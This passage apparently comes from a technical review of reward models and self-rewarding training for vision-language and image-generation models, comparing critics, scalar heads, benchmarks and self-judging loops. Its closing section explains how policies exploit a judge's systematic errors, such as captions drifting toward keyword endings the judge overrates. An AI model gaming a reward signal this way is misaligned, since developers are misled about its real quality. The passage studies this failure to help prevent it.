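| Written critic | Cross-entropy on every word | Scores or preferences, with written reasons | Must write an assessment for each verdict |
| Critic trained by reinforcement learning | Points for format and correct choice | Preference pairs, often after a smaller set with written reasons | Same per verdict, plus several assessments per pair in training |

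### LLaVA-Critic

*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) describes the best-documented written critic. Its training set has about 113,000 examples on 46,000 images, in two formats.

In each of 72,782 examples, the critic scores one answer. Its input is an image, a question, the answer, the scoring instructions and sometimes a reference answer. The researchers took the instructions from seven benchmarks that use GPT models as judges, and GPT-4o supplied the scores and reasons.

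In the other 40,100 examples, the critic compares two answers. In one of them, the photo shows a small train, and one answer says it has six cars while the other correctly says four. About 25,000 of these pairs come from VLFeedback, including 5,000 ties. The remaining 15,100 come from two datasets in which people ranked or corrected answers.

In these comparisons, the preference comes before the reason GPT-4o wrote for it. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason can't influence the preference that precedes it. The reason can help only by changing what the model learns during training.

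The researchers trained two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on this data for one epoch. The first results column below gives the correlation with GPT-4o's scores on the seven benchmarks. The other columns compare the judges with people, and the pair results leave out ties.

| Judge | Scores, against GPT-4o | Scores, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Pairs, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Pairs, WildVision Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
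| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% | 73.4% |

The critics learned to imitate GPT-4o much better than to match people's scores. Training also helped the small model far more than the large one, which even before training could choose between answers about as well as the trained 7B critic.

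LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores correlate better with people's scores than Prometheus-Vision's do, at only 0.213. But most of that difference comes from the newer base model. When the researchers trained a critic on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same base as Prometheus-Vision, its correlation was 0.228. That critic could also compare pairs, whereas Prometheus-Vision couldn't follow the instructions for that task.

To use LLaVA-Critic as a reward, the researchers had a policy write five answers to each question. The critic compared every pair in both orders, which takes 20 calls. If $a_{ij}$ is the score of answer $j$ relative to answer $i$, then answer $i$ earns

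$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The highest and lowest answers became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for three rounds, each starting from the newly trained policy. They estimate that GPT-4o would have charged about $690 for the same work. The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with different judges:

| Source of preferences | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
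|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with no critic training | 98.6 | 66.6 | 3.79 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 97.5 | 64.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic gave the best results on two of the three benchmarks, but the evidence for critic training is weaker than these results suggest. On WildVision-Bench, using the model without critic training as the judge gained 12.6 points, compared with 13.3 for LLaVA-Critic. GPT models also grade all three benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic learned from verdicts that GPT-4o gave using those benchmarks' own grading instructions.

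### Learning to judge from text

Reinforcement learning works better with many labeled pairs, and pairs that include images are scarce. Wang and colleagues therefore train their critic mostly on text, starting from the open VLM InternVL3.5:

1. They fine-tune it on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons, then run GRPO on 400,000 text preference pairs with the vision encoder frozen.
2. They continue GRPO on 20,000 multimodal pairs, with captions by GPT-5 in place of the images and videos.
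3. They have the critic reason from the captions, keep its most confident reasoning among the samples that agree with the majority verdict, and train it to reproduce both the caption and the reasoning from the image itself.
4. They finish with GRPO on 20,000 multimodal pairs that include the real images and videos.

The 8B critic scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a critic trained only on the multimodal pairs. Most of the improvement came from the text stage, since leaving it out lowered the score to 68.8%, while leaving out the last stage lowered it only to 72.6%.

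That could be a bad sign, since judges already rely too much on text. But the results on hallucination, where the judge has to notice invented details, don't show clear harm. The 8B critic improved by only 3.7 points on hallucination and 18.2 on general questions, while the 4B critic improved by 15.1 and 5.8.

Wang and colleagues also trained scalar reward models and critics on the same multimodal pairs, without the 400,000 extra text pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model was slightly ahead of the critic at 4B (61.2% to 60.5%) and slightly behind at 8B (64.3% to 66.6%). On pairs of generated images, the scalar model was ahead at both sizes. Writing out reasons therefore gave the critics no consistent advantage. The full method beat the scalar models, but it also trained on the text pairs, so that result is weak evidence about which design is better.

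### Similar averages with different strengths

The category scores on VL-RewardBench show how much two models with the same design can differ. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares many open judges on this benchmark. The table combines that paper's figures with Wang and colleagues' results for LLaVA-Critic, R1-Reward and MSRL.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
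|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| VL-MDR | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 54.6 | 38.3 | 59.1 | 50.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 77.4 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 71.8 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| MSRL-8B | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward have almost the same average score, but each beats the other by more than 14 points in one category. A developer who wants to reduce invented details in captions would have good reason to prefer Skywork-VL-Reward.

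Chen and colleagues built VL-MDR to make a scalar score easier to interpret. It has 21 quality dimensions, such as object counting and privacy. It selects the three most relevant to the image and question, scores the answer on each, and adds up the scores with weights that depend on the question. This still takes one pass per answer, and the separate scores show which dimension lowered the reward, provided each one measures the quality it is named for.

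Overlap between training and test data may have inflated some of these scores. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs also appear in RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right on 80% of those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them, but did no better on the remaining pairs. VL-MDR's training pool includes RLAIF-V.

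### Scoring several answers in one pass

A normal scalar model processes the image again for every answer. *You Only Judge Once* (April 2026) avoids this by putting the image, the question and all the answers into one sequence, with a separator between answers. The head reads the model's internal state at the last token of each answer and gives each a score. For $N$ answers, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

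With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Each answer's score can also take account of the answers before it. This could introduce order bias, because later answers can be compared with more of the group. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to prevent this. An answer's score also depends on the rest of its group, which suits GRPO but not filtering with a fixed threshold.

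The main model adapts Molmo2-4B, an open VLM, using 436,000 preference examples. It averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 and 66.5% for R1-Reward. Its best result was 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, where a version trained on 73,000 of the examples scored 62.1%. The extra data did not improve the score on Multimodal RewardBench, so some of it may closely resemble VL-RewardBench, which is a reason for some caution about the 82.2% result.

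GPT-5 also picked the best of four answers about an image much more often, 87.1% of the time compared with 62.5%. It wrote some of the answers, so a preference for its own answers may have raised its score.

With four answers, one-pass scoring was about twice as fast for images and up to 3.9 times as fast for video, where the visual input makes up most of the sequence. The speedup over judging every pair would be larger. However, accuracy was tested only with up to four answers.

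Whether scoring answers together in one pass also improves accuracy depends on the base model. With the smaller training set, Molmo2-4B averaged 64.8% with one-pass scoring and 54.0% with separate scoring. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 65.1% and 63.0%, but it did better with separate scoring on all three benchmarks of image-based answer pairs.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers per prompt. With the one-pass judge, its win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.98 to 4.25. With a judge that scored answers separately, these rose only to 55.8% and 4.17, and the reward stayed flat during training. The researchers attribute the larger gains to comparing answers directly. But separate scoring worked badly with Molmo2-4B as the judge's base model, so the smaller gains could reflect a less accurate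 judge. A GRPO run with the two Qwen judges would better distinguish between these explanations.

### Reward models for generated images

UnifiedReward judges video, generated images, and answers about images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it agreed with people on 70.9% of pairs of generated images, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o. UnifiedReward-Think, a version trained by reinforcement learning, reached 72.5%, and MSRL-8B reached 75.7%. High agreement on such pairs doesn't guarantee a useful training signal, since UnifiedReward rated the two images equally in almost half of Hong and colleagues' pairs of one clean and one defective image.

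Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, combine the scalar and written designs for image editing. During training, their model learns to rank edits and to write critiques of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

When it acts as a judge, it outputs only the score, so it costs no more than a scalar model. GPT-5 wrote the 200,000 training critiques. The researchers compared them with other kinds of text, using the same preference pairs:

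| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (editing) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ranking only | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Captions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques of the wrong images | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the recorded score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to fit the recorded score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

This is good evidence that training a judge to write reasons can help even if it never writes any later. About half of the gain came from captions alone, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from learning to describe the images.

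Yang and colleagues also report that Joint Reward Modeling beat GPT-5 by 7.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, with 69.3% against 61.9%. GPT-5 scored each edit separately in that comparison. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-5 compare two edits directly, it was right 73.8% of the time, more often than Joint Reward Modeling.

Training the image editor OmniGen2 with the joint model as the reward raised the editor's GEdit-Bench score from 6.42 to 7.42. Training it with the ranking-only version raised the score to 7.24. On ImageEdit-Bench, the gain was 0.50 with the joint model and 0.23 with the ranking-only version.

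### A reward model without preference labels

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) strips the scalar design down to its simplest form. The researchers freeze a Qwen3-VL model and train only a linear head on one of its intermediate layers. For an answer $y$, the head averages the layer's internal states $h_t$ over the answer's tokens and multiplies the result by a list of learned weights $w$:

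$$s(y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} h_t$$

For the 2B model, the head has 2,048 weights. Training it takes about a thousandth of the computation of fine-tuning the whole model, not counting the passes through the frozen model that both require.

The preferred answers are captions from the web, and a short program makes the rejected ones. It might change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". About two-thirds of the pairs use such substitutions. In the others, the program reorders and drops sentences, adds the end of another caption, or swaps in the caption of another image. It makes 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core.

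Changing one fact works better than simply using another image's caption as the rejected answer. A head trained to reject unrelated captions learns which topics go with an image, and a correct and an incorrect caption on the same topic can get the same score. Edited captions force it to separate the two. The original captions don't all have to be right, either. In the researchers' simplified model, if a share $\eta$ of them is correct, the ideal score gap between the correct and incorrect versions is

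$$\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90% are correct, the gap is about 2.2 in favor of the correct version.

Having a model write the rejected captions can produce a very inaccurate reward model. A head trained to prefer human captions over a VLM's captions of the same images learned to recognize human writing, and it was right on only 36% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench.

The choice of layer also matters. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2B model, 6 in the 4B model and 12 in the 8B and 32B models. For the 4B model, using the best layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The researchers chose the layer using that benchmark's labels, so the method uses human preferences for that choice, but not to train the head.

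The 32B version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points more than GPT-4o. The lead comes entirely from hallucination, where it scored 81.0% and GPT-4o scored 67.6%. GPT-4o was ahead on general questions (49.1% to 47.5%) and reasoning (70.5% to 66.3%). Hallucination accounts for 749 of the 1,247 pairs, and if the three categories counted equally, the lead would shrink to about 2.5 points. GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head scored 59.9%, level with GPT-4o but below the 64.6% that its own frozen Qwen3-VL-32B scored when it judged in words.

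### Equal scores from different rewards

Because the rest of the model is frozen, the researchers can show what determines the head's weights. Let $d$ be the difference between the averaged internal states of a preferred and a rejected answer. With a standard penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\, d\right]$$

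where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. The weights are an average of the differences in the training pairs, with the most emphasis on pairs the head still gets wrong or nearly wrong. Different pairs can therefore produce a different reward, even if both heads order a benchmark's pairs equally well.

To test this, the researchers sorted the edited captions by how much each edit lowered CLIP's similarity score. They trained one 2B head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The large-drop head scored 59.7% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the small-drop head scored 60.3%. The small-drop head did better on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, 78.4% to 72.0%, but worse on reasoning, 56.8% to 63.4%.

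The hallucination gap is almost three standard errors, so it probably isn't noise, but the reasoning gap might be. The difference between the two sets of pairs is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all the pairs the edit comes after that point. The researchers drew the set with the smallest drops from those pairs. The two heads may therefore differ because of where the edits fell in the caption, as well as what they changed.

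Neither kind of accuracy guaranteed better captions. The researchers sampled 16 captions per image from Qwen3-VL policies and measured how often the selected caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Across four tests, the rate was 37.1% for the policies' default captions and slightly worse, 39.7%, for those selected by the 8B head trained on edited captions. Perfect selection would have lowered it to 7.7%. The heads distinguished a caption from a copy with one error at least 93% of the time, but this didn't help them select the most truthful of 16 captions sampled from a policy.

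The researchers then trained a 2B head on the policies' own outputs. Automatic checks labeled 3,462 pairs by comparing answers with known answers and captions with lists of the objects in each image. This head reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects to 32.1%, about 5.1 points below the default. A version trained without one of the two caption sets still reduced the rate on that set by 4.1 points. But the retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced.

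The same object lists supplied the training labels and the final measure, so the result shows that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are more accurate in general. A head could do well on this measure by choosing captions that mention fewer objects. The training doesn't always lower benchmark accuracy. The retrained 2B head did slightly better than the old one on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and a 4B head trained on the edited captions and then on 2,400 checked pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0%.

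### Choosing a reward model

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the strong correlations that Li's and Hu's groups found between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results, because their judges ranged from weak to strong, while the heads here are close in accuracy. A benchmark can rule out a poor judge without identifying the best of several good ones. On difficult questions answered by an 8B policy, for example, the 2B head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%, although the 8B head scored higher on VL-RewardBench.

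A developer should therefore test the remaining candidates on the policy's own outputs by sampling several per prompt, letting each judge pick one, and having people or a reliable program grade the picks. The comparison should include simple alternatives. On those difficult questions, picking the answer that an untrained model gave the highest probability worked 76.0% of the time, about as well as the trained heads. Taking the policy's most common answer worked only 66.8% of the time, but it beat the trained heads on the standard benchmarks MathVista and MMMU.

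The test also needs enough prompts. With 2,000 prompts across the four caption tests, the 5.1-point improvement had a margin of error of about 2 points. A similar experiment on generated images used only 160 prompts. Selecting images with a retrained 8B head raised the share that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points over random selection, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. That margin is too wide to tell whether the head was better than CLIP, which gained 3.0 points.

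A head that selects well may still not be as useful for training. When the researchers trained the 2B policy with DPO, pairs chosen by the 8B head lowered the share of captions that mention absent objects from 44.6% to 39.0%. Pairs labeled by the automatic checks lowered it to 41.4%, and randomly labeled pairs to 41.2%. More than half of the head's apparent benefit therefore didn't require a judge, so a trial run needs a control with random labels.

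## Models that reward their own outputs

A developer can also do without a separate judge and have the policy judge its own outputs. The loop has five steps:

1. The model generates several outputs for each input.
2. The same model scores or compares them.
3. A program keeps the best outputs, forms preference pairs, or turns the scores into advantages.
4. Training updates the model.
5. The updated model starts again from the first step.

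### When the loop can help

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's outputs is correct. As a judge, the model accepts a share $a$ of the correct outputs and a share $b$ of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

When a model judges its own outputs, the ones it accepts are correct more often than its outputs overall only if it accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect ones. For example, if 40% of its outputs are correct and it accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest, 67% of the accepted outputs are correct.

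The model's errors as a judge must also differ from its errors as a generator. Suppose a model draws violinists, and 40% of the images are correct, 30% have the wrong number of people, and 30% show a violin with five strings. As a judge, it rejects every image with the wrong number of people and accepts all the others. If training makes the model reproduce the mix of images it accepted, 57% of its next images will be correct, but 43% will show five strings, up from 30%. Further rounds can't fix this, because the judge now accepts everything the generator draws. The self-preference that Koyama and colleagues measured in all 12 of their VLMs suggests that shared errors are a real risk.

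### Answers about images

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced self-rewarding training for text, and *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) is an early version for VLMs. The VLM writes several candidate answers, scores them step by step, trains on the resulting preferences with DPO, and repeats the process. The scores include a constraint based on the image. Without it, the model could score text highly just because it assigns that text a high probability, even if the text doesn't match the image.

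Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, replace the score with a test. The model first sees the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then tries to answer the same question from the description alone. For a question $q$, a description $c$ and a known correct answer $a^*$, the description's reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model's answer from } (c, q) \text{ is } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

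If the question is how many chairs are at a table, "a round table with four chairs" passes, while "a dining table with some chairs" will probably fail. The method is only partly self-rewarding because it needs the correct answer to every training question. This requirement also prevents the model from earning the reward just by agreeing with itself.

The first answer earns a separate reward for being correct. Adding the two rewards would hide which part worked, because a right answer with a poor description would get the same total as a wrong answer with a good description. Vision-SR1 therefore calculates a separate advantage for each reward and gives the two equal weight in the update. The judge is always the current policy, so it changes during training.

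Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions. For comparison, they also trained the same models with only the answer reward. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers that weren't multiple choice.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
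| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The description reward added less than two points for the two Qwen models, and ordinary training on correct answers provided most of their gain. It added 3.5 points for MiMo-VL. The extra pass takes fairly little time, with twenty training steps for a 7B model taking about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

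It is less clear whether the models learned to look more carefully. The second pass also gives them practice at reasoning from text, and the 7B Qwen model scored 2.7 points higher on the text-only test MMLU-Pro when trained with both rewards than with the answer reward alone. The description reward also has loopholes, since a description can state the answer outright and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good description. As in *CapRL*, the reward does not penalize false details that don't affect the answer.

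The researchers measured reliance on guesses by counting how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini couldn't get the answer from the model's description. They report that the description reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. But the seven benchmark results they list average 8.7% with and without the reward, so this test shows no improvement at that size. For the 3B model, the listed results average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

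### Unified models that judge their own images

Unified multimodal models, which both understand and generate images, are obvious candidates for self-rewarding because they can often detect that an image doesn't match a prompt even when they can't generate a correct image for that prompt themselves. Four recent methods use this ability in different ways.

**Scores for regions and for the whole image.** In *SRUM*, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) have the unified model BAGEL generate images from prompts that combine several objects and attributes. A separate segmentation model proposes boxes around the objects. BAGEL's understanding module then identifies what is in each box and scores it from −1 to 1. It also scores the layout of the whole image, and the method converts this score to a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

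These scores determine how strongly the generator learns to reproduce each part of its own image. With $R$ as the score of a region, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha R \cdot (\text{error})^2\right] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{error})^2\right]$$

The error is the difference between the generator's prediction and the prediction that would reproduce the saved image. Each region's error has a weight of $\alpha R + 0.5$, where $\alpha$ is the layout score and $R$ is the region's score. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", the judge gave one image 1.00 for layout, 0.95 for the horse and 0.50 for the microwave, so the horse had a weight of 1.45 and the microwave 1.0. With the same layout score, a region that scored −0.7 would have a weight of −0.2, and training would push the generator away from it. If the layout score were only 0.5, that region would have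 a weight of +0.15, and the generator would still learn to copy it slightly.

The understanding module stays frozen. Removing the regional scores lowered the T2I-CompBench score by 1.04 points, so they account for only part of the 4.4-point gain. On T2I-ReasonBench, BAGEL's score rose from 43.8 to 45.4 when it trained on its own images without rewards, and to 46.8 with rewards, so more than half of the 3-point gain didn't need a judge. BAGEL had reasoned about each prompt before drawing the training images, so training on them may have taught it to draw better without that step.

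On T2I-CompBench, training raised BAGEL's score from 82.18 to 86.55 without reasoning and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. The abstract gives a larger gain, from 82.18 to 88.37, because it compares BAGEL without reasoning, before training, to BAGEL with reasoning, after training. Qwen2.5-VL graded these results. Scores from older specialized graders also improved, by 1.3 to 3.3 points in six categories when BAGEL didn't reason first.

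In UniCorn, by Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), BAGEL also writes the prompts. It wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories as the proposer, drew eight images for each prompt as the solver, and scored each image from 0 to 10 as the judge, using a rubric for the prompt's category. UniCorn dropped any prompt whose best image scored below 7.

BAGEL then trained on four kinds of examples made from these results:

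- drawing the best image from the prompt
- recovering the prompt from that image
- predicting the judge's assessment
- turning a low-scoring image into a high-scoring one

The judge is therefore not frozen, and it learns partly from its own verdicts. If those verdicts are wrong, this training reinforces the mistakes.

The last three kinds of examples were essential. When the researchers trained BAGEL only to draw the best images, its score on TIIF, a test of following instructions, rose from 71.0 to 72.3 for short prompts, but its score on the perception part of MME, a test of image understanding, fell from 1,685 to 311. With all four kinds, it scored 74.7 on TIIF and 1,660 on MME. Training only on the selected images would have left a slightly better generator after the first round, but a judge too damaged for a second. UniCorn ran for only one round, so it doesn't show whether the full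 mixture would keep the judge working over several.

Han and colleagues also built a test called UniCycle. A model draws an image from a prompt and then answers questions about the image, and an outside model checks the answers against the prompt. BAGEL's score rose from 36.6 to 46.5. UniCycle measures consistency better than correctness, because a model can pass by drawing a purple car when the prompt asks for a blue one and then describing the car as blue.

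**The likelihood of the prompt.** *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards an image, as SpectraReward does, by how well the model can predict the original prompt from it. The reward is the geometric mean of the prompt's token probabilities instead of the average of their logarithms. The two average log-probabilities in the earlier cat example, −0.90 and −1.30, become rewards of 0.41 and 0.27. The ranking is the same, but unusual wording now multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor, but subtracting the group mean doesn't, so a developer who skipped the division would give less weight to prompts with unusual words.

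Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni on 50,000 text prompts with GRPO, which raised its GenEval score from 68 to 81. In the paper's equations, the generator and the judge have the same parameters, with no frozen copy of the judge. The reward also rose throughout training, but the GenEval gain is stronger evidence of improvement because GenEval checks the images with separate object detectors.

**Consistent answers and captions.** The method of Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, needs only unlabeled images. A proposer writes questions about an image, and a solver answers each one several times, with the instructions worded differently each time. The solver earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. The proposer earns more for questions of medium difficulty, which the method judges partly by how much the answers vary:

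$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here, $p_c$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $c$. If four of five attempts agree, $H$ is 0.50, and if all five agree, it is 0. But a model can give the same answer five times with low confidence each time, so the researchers also measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They use the value from whichever of the answer's first five tokens has the widest spread.

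To train the generator, the solver captions a real image and the generator generates a new image from the caption. The solver then answers the same questions about both images, and the generator receives a higher reward when the answers match. It also receives a reward when the solver's caption of the new image matches the original caption.

The main network stays frozen, but the solver, a small set of added weights, keeps changing. This matters because answers can agree without being accurate. If the solver outputs "four legs" for every dog, it earns the full consistency reward, and the generator can draw a three-legged dog without losing any of the reward for matching answers.

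| Method | Is the judge frozen? | Starting model | Reported gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM | Yes | BAGEL | T2I-CompBench: 82.2 to 86.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| UniCorn | No | BAGEL | TIIF, short prompts: 71.0 to 74.7 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Prompt likelihood | No frozen copy in the equations | X-Omni | GenEval: 68 to 81 | Object detectors |
| Ask, Solve, Generate | Main network only | BAGEL | GenEval: 82 to 85 | Object detectors |

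An outside model or detector measured the gain in every case, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the judges' own scores. But the gains are hard to compare. Han and colleagues report that UniCorn raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 78 to 82, while Thawkar and colleagues start at 82. Huang and colleagues measured 84.0 for BAGEL before any training. These starting scores differ by more than either method's reported gain.

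### Verified charts and self-selected images

The clearest test so far compares images that a model selected itself with images that a program verified. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with a version of BAGEL that they had trained to draw charts, answer questions about them and write plotting programs. On 336 chart requests, its charts met 45.7% of the requirements, such as the right title, colors and bar heights.

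The researchers first had the model draw two charts for each of 15,320 requests and trained it on the one it scored higher, which raised the result by 0.5 points. They then trained the original model for the same number of steps on the same requests, but used charts drawn by programs the model had written, after a checker had confirmed that each chart matched its request. This raised the result by 8.6 points.

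The difference arises because a judge can detect an error without providing a correct example. It can lower a chart's score because the third bar is too low, but the generator still has no image in which the bar is the right height. If both charts being compared have serious errors, even the better one is a flawed example.

By a rough calculation, choosing the better of two charts could improve the training data only slightly. Each chart in the test has about 30 requirements. If the model meets each with a probability of 45.7%, independently of the others, the chart chosen by a perfect judge would meet about 51% of them. The generator would still be training on charts that failed almost half their requirements, whereas the verified charts met every requirement the program checked.

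This result is limited to choosing between two images in a single round. Sampling more images would help if some of them were correct. If a model draws a correct image 30% of the time, a group of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one, but at a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 8%.

### Four rounds with a program as the check

In the full method, the model still judges its own charts, but only to decide what it should practice. Each round has four steps:

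1. The model draws charts for a fixed set of requests and answers questions about them to find its errors.
2. Fixed rules plan new charts, with more of the kinds that the model gets wrong.
3. The model writes two programs for each planned chart. A checker runs them and compares what they drew with the plan.
4. The verified charts train the generator. The model's understanding side trains on correct programs and on questions about charts, some of which contain deliberate changes such as swapped colors.

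The table gives the percentage of requirements met after four rounds. The harder requests use rarer words and new number formats.

| Training | Main requests | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| More training on the original data | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Verified charts, spread evenly | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| Full method, but errors found by the original judge | 60.0 | 55.2 |
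| Full method | 60.2 | 56.2 |

Verified charts account for 11.0 of the 14.5 points gained on the main requests. Aiming the new charts at the model's errors added the other 3.5, although the version used for comparison, which spread new charts evenly, also never moved on to new vocabulary. Updating the judge between rounds made almost no difference on the main requests and added only one point on the harder ones.

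These scores came from the starting model's own judge, which was kept frozen. That could have favored the method, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which shares no weights or training data with their model. This judge graded the charts more strictly, but the gain on the main requests was even larger, from 37.4% to 57.9%.

The judge improved much less on the model's own charts than on charts that programs had drawn and then altered. On the altered charts, its accuracy on questions whose answers had changed rose from 55.6% to 87.4%. When people checked 392 of its possible verdicts on the model's own charts, its accuracy had risen only from 78.5% to 82.4% after three rounds. It still accepted 34.1% of the missing requirements, the same share as at the start. The gain on the model's own charts came entirely from wrongly rejecting fewer requirements that the charts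 met.

These missed errors do limited harm in the full method because the judge only has to identify the model's weakest areas, not decide which images are good enough to train on. Its ranking of those areas closely matched people's, with a correlation of at least 0.82. In a loop that trains on whatever the judge accepts, the same errors would end up in the training data.

### Why photographs may be different

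The gains didn't carry over well even to other charts. On StructT2IBench, a harder chart benchmark, the score rose only from 11.0% to 11.9%. The model also lost some general ability to understand images, falling from 52.1% to 49.1% on MMMU.

One difference between photographs and charts favors self-rewarding for photographs. The starting model met 45.7% of the chart requirements but scored 82.9 on GenEval, which uses simple prompts about objects. With prompts like these, a group of samples will usually contain a correct image for the judge to find, so selection could work much better than it did for charts.

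The second difference is that a short program can specify everything that matters in a bar chart and produce a correct image when run, but no comparable program exists for a dog leaping for a frisbee, with natural fur, plausible legs and the right shadows. Errors in the dog image are therefore harder to catch. A detector can confirm that the dog and the frisbee are there, but the detector and the model's own judge may both miss a fifth leg.

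## How captioners and image generators exploit a judge

A judge that agrees with people on most ordinary outputs can still be a bad training target, because training changes the outputs the judge has to score. The policy moves toward whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

### How training finds the judge's errors

Suppose a captioner writes four captions for a photo. Each caption's score is its true quality plus the judge's error, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages (the numbers are invented):

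| Caption | True quality | Judge's error | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.73 |
| B | 6 | −2 | 4 | −0.73 |
| C | 5 | +3 | 8 | +1.21 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1.21 |

The errors add up to zero, so this judge's scores are right on average. But GRPO pushes hardest toward C, the third-best caption, and away from B, which is better.

Random errors like these would mostly cancel out over many groups. Damage builds up when an error has a cause that the policy can repeat. Suppose the judge overrated C because it ended in a string of keywords. The update makes keyword endings more common, the judge overrates those captions too, and the next update makes them more common still. If 1% of captions had such endings at first, a developer who read a hundred captions before the run might not have noticed any. If each update then raised the odds of such an ending by half, 37% of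 captions would have one after 10 updates and 97% after 20.

Error can also account for more of a high score as training goes on. If true quality and the judge's error vary independently and normally, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ and an average error of zero, then the expected error of an output that scores $s$ points above average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error} \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

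With $\sigma_e = 1$ and $\sigma_q = 2$, error makes up 20% of the lead. If the policy's outputs then become more alike in quality, so that $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5, error makes up 80%.

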